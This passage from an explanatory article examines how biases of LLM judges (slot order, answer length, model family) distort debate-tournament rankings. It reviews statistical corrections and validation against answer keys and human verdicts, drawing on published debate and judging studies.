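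The proof applies only to traits that stay constant for each contestant. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a chatbot's answers vary in length, so the statistical model can compare how the chatbot does when its answers are longer and when they are shorter. An organiser can do the same if A's speeches have 180 words in some debates and 250 in others. But the length coefficient still measures an association, because A may write longer speeches when it has more to say. In that case, correcting for length also removes part of A's argument quality from its score.

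### Fifteen judges with and without a correction

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* also tests the penalty both when the assumption behind it is true and when it is false. In the main experiment, each set contained 30 answers about the Moon. Each answer consisted of six statements, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half the answers, each statement was followed by an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information. Fifteen models compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers counted how many of the five best answers were ranked in the top five.

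| Judge | Slot coefficient | Best five found without correction | Best five found with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.84 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 93% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.35 | 50% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +1.08 | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 100% | 100% |
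| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | +1.74 | 12% | 8% |

A negative slot coefficient means the judge favours the second slot. Given two equally good answers, DeepSeek-chat would choose the first 8% of the time, while DeepSeek-Coder would choose it 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no slot preference here, although it strongly favoured the second slot in the BayesJudge tests of summaries.

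A slot preference did little harm when the judge read every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two equal answers 80% of the time and still found all five of the best answers, though in only one set. The table's large gains come from correcting for the added clauses. Combining the two orders without that correction left the five most improved judges at 61% on average, the same as before.

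Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, because the other three improved judges had at most five sets each. Seven of the fifteen judges made no mistakes before the correction. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the shorter answers, the correction made the result a little worse.

The researchers had assigned the extra clauses almost independently of quality, so the assumption behind the correction was true by design. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, people rated longer summaries higher, and the same kind of correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 produced the reference ranking, it reduced the share from 58% to 52%.

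A correction for length and formatting greatly improved judgments on LLMBar questions whose worse answer was designed to look attractive. In one group of these questions, GPT-4o mini's agreement with the right answers rose from 58% to 86%. However, the researchers used right answers to fit the correction, so although the result shows that length misled GPT-4o mini, it doesn't show that this could have been detected from the model's verdicts alone.

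In simulations, correcting for the trait helped less as its correlation with quality rose, and did harm once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. In debates, the correlation between speech length and quality may well be above that threshold, since longer speeches can answer more objections.

### Three bias estimates from MT-Bench

Katoch and colleagues fitted their combined model to GPT-4's verdicts and scores on MT-Bench. They report the following effects in log-odds.

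| Effect | Estimate | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First slot | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 |
| Longer answer | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | None |

Given these effects, an answer would beat an otherwise equal one 46% of the time if it were listed first, 54% if it were one standard deviation longer, and 60% if it came from the judge's model family. Katoch and colleagues conclude that the biases are significant and large enough to distort the ranking.

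The printed interval for the slot effect includes zero, which contradicts that conclusion, but the interval may contain a misprint. The estimate should lie in the middle of such an interval, and it would if the upper limit were −0.076 instead of +0.076. The slot effect would then be real but small.

The family effect is the largest of the three and has the weakest support. Its estimate has no interval, and the problem with fixed traits also applies. If GPT-4 is the only judge, whether a model comes from OpenAI never changes, so GPT-4's verdicts can't be used to separate a preference for OpenAI's models from higher quality. Katoch and colleagues use a penalty in the fit, which may determine the estimate. GPT-4 also did best in the human votes in the *OSCAR* study, so part of its lead could appear as family preference in a penalised fit even if the judge had none. The scores GPT-4 gives to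 single answers don't solve the problem, because the same preference could raise them.

If GPT-4 favours its own family, removing that bias should lower the family's strengths, yet the models related to the judge receive the largest upward corrections. The corrections for slot and length could outweigh the family correction only in unusual circumstances. Even if a related model never had the favoured slot, the slot correction would offset at most 0.165 of the 0.411 that the family correction removes, and the model's answers would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations shorter than its opponents' to make up the rest. More likely, the two sets of strengths are on different scales. The corrected model also uses scores, and if this stretches the scale, strong models would move up and weak ones down, so the shifts would not measure bias.

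About one in ten pairs of models switch order between the uncorrected and corrected rankings. Katoch and colleagues didn't compare either ranking with human votes, so they can't tell which is better. In their simulations of 30 models, where the true order was known, the corrected ranking was usually closer to that order than rankings by win rate or average score, especially when the tournament matched models unevenly. But real biases may not take the same form as the simulated ones.

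### Applying the algebra to debates

None of these studies fits the full equation to a debate tournament, but the proof shows that the terms an organiser could estimate are those for influences that can change while the debaters stay the same.

The model can estimate a motion's imbalance from role swaps, just as it estimates a slot preference from slot swaps, because adjusting A's strength can't account for an advantage that helps A in one debate and B in the next. It still can't separate the effect of side from the effect of seat if PRO always opens.

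If one debater writes all the questions, a statistical model can't separate the advantage of writing them from that debater's strength, because both are present in all of its debates. If A is the writer, adding 0.5 to A's strength and subtracting 0.5 from the writing advantage leaves every prediction about A unchanged. Predictions for debates between B and C don't depend on either number.

If several debaters write questions, the crossed design described earlier makes it possible to estimate the advantage of writing them, because the writer varies while the debaters stay the same. With only two writers, the estimate depends on the assumption that both gain equally from their own questions. The model also treats the advantage as a fixed amount added to the difference in strength, so it can't describe an advantage that is larger against weak opponents than against strong ones.

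If there is only one judge, its family preference is fixed and can't be separated from the debaters' quality. In Cao and Zhao's tournament, GPT-4o was the only judge for the main ratings, and three of the eleven debaters were OpenAI models. GPT-4o itself finished fifth, just behind Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its verdicts are compatible with a bias either for or against its own family, so the three models' ratings could be too high or too low.

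Adding a judge from another family doesn't always separate contestant quality from judge bias. *OSCAR* gives an example with two families, each with one contestant and one judge, in which both judges split their verdicts evenly. This would happen if the contestants were equally good and the judges fair. It would also happen if the first contestant were better by one unit, its own family's judge undervalued it by one unit, and the other judge favoured the contestant from its own family by one unit.

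The organiser can rule out the second explanation by assuming that both judges favour their own families to the same degree, or she can add a judge from a third family. If the first contestant were better by one unit, that judge would choose it 73% of the time, provided the judge has no preference between the two families' styles. Any such preference would become part of the contestants' estimated strengths.

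### Trusted labels and paired renderings

The organiser can get the missing information about a fixed trait by collecting some verdicts from a source she trusts or by changing the trait herself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests both methods on its short answers.

The first method uses a small set of trusted labels, called anchors, to decide whether to apply a correction. Each anchor records which of two answers people or a stronger judge considered better. The organiser fits the model with and without the correction and uses the corrected version only if it agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one.

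This rule wrongly applied the correction twice in 6,000 trials with five anchors each. It never did so with ten or more anchors, although the true error rate could still be as high as 6% of the sets. The rule often missed useful corrections. When the trait was misleading, it applied the correction in 22% of trials with five anchors and 59% of trials with 40.

In a debate tournament, people would have to read whole transcripts to provide the labels. A strong LLM would be cheaper, but if it shares the first judge's bias toward long speeches, its labels will make the biased verdicts look correct. The organiser can reduce the labelling by choosing debates between models whose relative ranking changes with the correction, because the other debates can't show which ranking is right. She would also need new labels if she moved from science to ethics motions, since length may be a better sign of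 quality in one than in the other.

The second method has the judge directly compare two versions of the same content written in different styles. Because the versions are equal in quality, only the judge's style bias and position bias can affect the verdict. Suppose it chooses the wordier version 80% of the time when that version comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.9, is the judge's bias toward wordiness, and half their difference, 0.5, is its bias toward the first slot.

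This solves the problem in the proof, because the same quality now occurs with two values of the trait. The researchers wrote short and wordy versions of the same answers and specified in the model which versions belonged together. The verdicts then contained evidence about the taste for wordiness, and this evidence grew as they added answers. When they analysed the same verdicts as if the versions were unrelated, the evidence was again exactly zero.

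A debate can't match a speech against its own paraphrase, but she can get the same kind of evidence by padding A's speeches in a finished debate, as in the earlier test for length bias. If A wins 60% of the time with its original speeches and 71% with padded ones, the effect of padding is 0.5 units. With 100 debates and one verdict on each version, the margin of error could be as large as 0.6, so she would need several hundred debates to measure an effect of this size. She should also rewrite speeches by several debaters, because padding may help a terse debater more than a wordy one.

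The method works less well for tone or the habits of a model family, because rewriting those can also change the argument. It also covers only the traits that the organiser thinks to vary. If the judge favours historical examples and nobody tests for it, the effect remains in the debaters' estimated strengths.

To measure what persuades informed people, the organiser also needs their verdicts on both versions, so that she can subtract only the difference between the judge's taste and theirs.

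## Checking verdicts against known answers and human judges

Even after the organiser has cancelled the effects of side, seat and slot, A's lead over B may reflect only one judge's preferences. To find out, she has to compare the verdicts with a standard that doesn't depend on the judge, such as an answer key or the verdicts of people who read the same debates.

### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story, and each defended one of two answers. The judge couldn't read the story and had to rely on the debaters' arguments and quotations. A program checked the quotations against the text. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per argument because GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer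 arguments when judging.

For comparison, Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

| Judge | No help | One-sided advocacy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The LLM judge did no better than chance without help, so its accuracy in debates came from what the debaters told it. People could sometimes guess the answer from the question alone. An LLM that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

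The LLM judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, while each human judge saw a random order. The order affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy more than any other judge's. In debates, it affected GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy about as much as the human judges' accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues extended the test to nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, again did better with debate than when answering alone. On the text tasks without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone.

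A debater that has read a hidden text can show the judge new evidence. When the judge already has all the evidence, the debate helps only if the judge can tell good reasoning from bad. Debate rankings also depend on the judge's ability to do this.

### Why average accuracy hides order effects

Kenton and colleagues found that judging both orders instead of one random order made no significant difference to average accuracy, and they concluded that randomising the order is enough. That is right for measuring accuracy, but it doesn't show that the order had little effect. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, both methods give an average accuracy of 70%. The judges often favoured one position, and did so more strongly in debates than in the other formats.

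The test also can't show how many verdicts changed because of the order alone, since Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reverse order instead of reusing the old ones.

Their comparison of simultaneous and sequential speeches has a similar weakness. Accuracy was about the same in both formats, so they infer that having the last word is unimportant. But the last word helps the correct side in some debates and hurts it in others, so these effects mostly cancel out in the average. Suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time if seats made no difference, and closing adds 0.5 to a side's log-odds of winning. The judge is then right 83% of the time when the correct side closes and 65% when it opens, which averages to 74%. Accuracy falls by only one point, yet the closer would win 62% of debates between equally good opponents. Checking verdicts against known answers can therefore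 miss a seat effect that would matter a great deal in a ranking without role swaps.

### Whether higher-rated debaters help the judge

Both studies also rated the debaters by how often they persuaded the judge, then checked whether higher-rated debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters, built from four models with different methods of improving their arguments. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, especially if they were higher-rated. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, verdicts were also more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker relationship, mostly on tasks with hidden articles.

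This is encouraging for anyone who wants debates to reveal the truth, but a debater's rating doesn't measure its truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive it is when defending a true answer than a false one. Suppose A's persuasiveness is 1.5 when it defends a true answer and 0.5 when it defends a false one, while B's is 1.0 in both cases. If they debate each other and swap answers, their ratings are equal. But when A debates itself, the judge picks the true answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% when B debates itself. An organiser with an answer key can report both the rating and the truth advantage for each debater.

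The truth advantage may also depend on the debaters' training. Debaters in Khan and colleagues' study often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so Khan and colleagues chose the most plausible wrong answers, which reduced the problem. A model trained to win debates might defend falsehoods more effectively.

### What the judge knew before the debate

A judge can be accurate after a debate because it already knew the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges therefore chose between a true and a false statement both before and after reading a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions on ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The study included five experiments with 507 people in total and more than 40 experiments with LLM judges.

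| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate judge after the debates, but it was already right 93% of the time before them. GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant but small, at only about 11 more correct verdicts in 200. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The clearest change among these models was Gemma's fall to roughly chance level.

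People's accuracy rose the most, but their final accuracy wasn't clearly better than chance. The percentages correspond to 92 participants, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. The participants also started below 50%, partly because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about the subject. If reading the debate had only made them guess again, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The people who heard one-sided advocacy started at 51% and ended at 49%, so guessing again wouldn't have raised their accuracy.

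In another experiment, researchers put either a correct or a mistaken general belief about the subject into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions and had it judge the same debates. It was right 93% of the time with the correct belief and 8% with the mistaken one. The model may simply have been playing its assigned role, but its accuracy had little to do with how well the debaters argued.

An organiser can run the same kind of check on open motions by asking the judge to predict the winner before it sees any speeches. If its later verdicts nearly always match its predictions, the debaters have had little influence on the verdicts.

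### When both debaters may be wrong

Assigning the debaters a true and a false answer guarantees that exactly one debater is right. Elasky and Nakasako (2026) removed this guarantee by letting debaters choose their own answers to coding tasks and visual puzzles. The judge could accept both answers, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3 4B judged the larger Qwen3 8B.

Verdicts were less accurate after debate than after one-sided advocacy in 11 of 16 conditions, about as accurate in four and more accurate in one. The largest problem arose when both answers were wrong. On coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini answers, the judge was right in 11% of such cases after a debate, compared with 62% when each model defended its own answer without replying to the other. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one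 of them must be right.

They also showed the judge the answers without any speeches. In nearly every condition, it did as well as or better than it had with them, so the arguments did not measurably improve its accuracy. A tournament in which the judge has to name a winner would hide this weakness, because one debater would win even if both were wrong.

The result doesn't apply to every judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study by the same two researchers and a colleague, found that debate helped in three pairings of critic and judge, raising macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge usually checked the critic's objections for itself.

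Where debate didn't help, the judges checked less. Real checking was involved in 82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts with one-sided advocacy and 31% with debate. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero, but the judge rejected the objection because it wrongly believed the code handled zero separately.

### Correct verdicts and good arguments

A judge that always picks the correct answer might still be a poor judge of argument quality. Suppose A argues that Canberra is the capital of Australia because it is the country's largest city, while B makes a careful case for Sydney. A judge that knows the answer will correctly choose A, even though B argued better.

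The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. The researchers read all of those debates and found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and hadn't responded adequately to its opponent in 26%. Some of these judges may have been right that the other side argued better, but their verdicts count as mistakes when checked against the known answers.

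On mathematics problems, a correct answer can be an even weaker sign of a good argument. In trials for *When does debate help a weak judge?*, models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have memorised. Because the judge had to assess only the final answer, a critic could find a real flaw in the reasoning and still lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

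An answer key can show that a judge is easily misled, but it can't rank debaters by argument quality. For that, the organiser needs debates where she knows one side argued worse. In *DebateFlow*, a benchmark by the GitHub developer shippy, a program generates four-speech debates and can give one side a deliberate weakness: weak evidence, dropped arguments, gaps in logic or failure to meet the burden of proof.

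She could use this method with her own debaters by giving A the flaw in half of its debates on each motion. If A wins 60% of debates without the flaw and 35% with it, the judge responds to the flaw. If A still wins 58% with it, the judge either overlooks the flaw or gives it little weight. A person should first check that the flaw is there and that nothing else has changed, since a model may follow the instruction badly, or an instruction to use weak evidence may also make the speech shorter. The test covers only the flaws the organiser thinks to plant, and it doesn't show how heavily a sensible listener would penalise them.

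### Human ratings of speeches and debates

People can judge the arguments themselves, even on motions without a correct answer. In *Debatable Intelligence*, for example, human raters scored single speeches, each with no opponent, seat or slot. Seat and slot effects therefore can't explain the systematic differences the study found between LLM judges and people.

But scoring single speeches leaves out much of what makes a good debater. Debater A might write excellent opening speeches yet ignore every objection debater B raises. The assigned side can still affect the score, because a debater may write a better speech for an easier side.

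*This House Debates AI* compared Llama 3.1 405B with experienced debaters in complete debates of six speeches each. The model faced 20 opponents, and five people rated each of the 100 debates without knowing who the debaters were. The model's 51.2% win rate probably means it received 256 of the 500 votes. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if all the votes were independent, and about 10 if the five raters of each debate always agreed. The model could therefore be somewhat better or worse than its average opponent.

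The model also placed sixth of 21 debaters by average score. Each person took part in only about five debates, so a few more debates could easily have changed the ranking.

These votes measure success with human readers, but they can't alone show whether an LLM judge would have agreed. An organiser could find out by having her LLM judge the same transcripts. She would also need to know who argued which side, because even five careful raters may prefer the debater with the easier case.

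Human verdicts can also contain order effects. The audience on debate.org favoured the side that spoke last in about two thirds of debates, and the detective-story study suggests that human judges may favour the first speaker in other formats. Human verdicts therefore need role swaps as much as LLM verdicts do.

Khan and colleagues found some evidence that people and LLMs would rank debaters differently. Their LLM judges' ratings implied that a version of Claude 2.1 would win about 69% of its debates against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But people who judged each model's debates separately did so with very similar accuracy. This evidence is indirect because the study didn't measure which model people preferred.

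### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on rankings

Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree often. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for the small Qwen2.5 7B. A person and a model that are each right 70% of the time would agree on only 58% of claims if their errors were unrelated. The study therefore also compared human and LLM verdicts claim by claim.

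Correlation between scores isn't enough either. A judge that gives every speech two points more than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which isn't about debates, tested 54 LLM judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also met its standard for agreement. That standard was based on how well people agreed with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801. An organiser also needs to know how often people agree with one another, because 75% agreement between an LLM judge and people is good if two people also agree on 75% of debates, but poor if they agree on 95%.

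For a ranking, the direction of a judge's disagreements with people matters more than their number. Suppose people prefer A to B in 50 debates out of 100. One LLM judge agrees with them in 90 debates but picks A in the other ten, so A wins 60. Another agrees in only 70 but picks A in 15 of the other 30 and B in 15, so A wins 50, which matches the human result despite the lower agreement.

Agreement among LLM judges can't replace these checks, because judges can make the same errors. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) evaluated debate systems that look up evidence for their replies. Estimates of the judges' accuracy based on their agreement with each other didn't reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for Quality, the conversational principle that people should say only what they have good reason to believe.

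### A validation study for a debate ranking

None of these studies had people judge a full tournament between language models with sides and seats varied independently. Such a study could show whether people and the LLM judge would rank the debaters in the same order once the effects of side and seat are removed.

Suppose the organiser wants to check a ranking of five models. She could have each of the four neighbouring pairs debate 25 motions, with each model arguing each side from each seat. Each pair would need four debates per motion, which makes 400 debates in total. If three people read each debate, she needs 1,200 human verdicts. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in more than a thousand hours, or at least nine minutes each, and at that rate the reading would take about 190 hours. The margin of error for each pair would be roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, which is enough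 to confirm a lead of 65 to 35 but not one of 55 to 45.

Each person should read only one debate per motion, because the arguments in one debate could affect how they judge the next. Readers also shouldn't know which models are debating or, if this can be withheld ethically, that the debaters are models. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) notes that knowing or suspecting that an AI was involved influenced people in its debate experiments.

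The organiser should also ask readers for their opinion on the motion before they read the debate. In *This House Debates AI*, raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner. The speeches may have persuaded them, or they may have adjusted their opinions to fit their verdicts. With those earlier opinions, she can at least test whether readers mostly vote for the side they already supported.

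Readers need to be able to call a tie. If they are forced to choose and split evenly between A and B, they may all have thought the debate was equal, or half may have clearly preferred each side. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices can't distinguish these cases. If 60% of forced choices go to A, the true share of ties could be zero, with 60% preferring A and 40% preferring B. It could also be half, with 30% preferring A, 20% preferring B, and the readers who saw a tie splitting their votes 60 to 40.

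The organiser can then fit the same statistical model, with terms for side and seat, to the human and LLM verdicts and compare the debaters' strengths. *DIAL* estimates order effects in one step and adjusts to a limited number of human preferences in another, and its results include the uncertainty from both. Ignoring the uncertainty in the order effects would make the final ranking look more certain than it is.

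The organiser should compare people's verdicts with the LLM ranking before and after any correction for length or style, as with the anchor labels in the previous section. Corrections can make a ranking less accurate when the judge is unbiased. In a simulation of this case, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that adding bias terms reduced the share of the best items identified from 86% to 79%. If the organiser uses some human verdicts to choose a correction, she has to test it on motions she didn't use to choose it.

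Finally, the comparison covers only the judge the organiser used. Khan and colleagues found that replacing the judge changed the order of some of their 20 debaters, so she can't assume that the old human verdicts support a newer judge's ranking. She can, however, keep the transcripts and human verdicts and have the new judge read the same debates.
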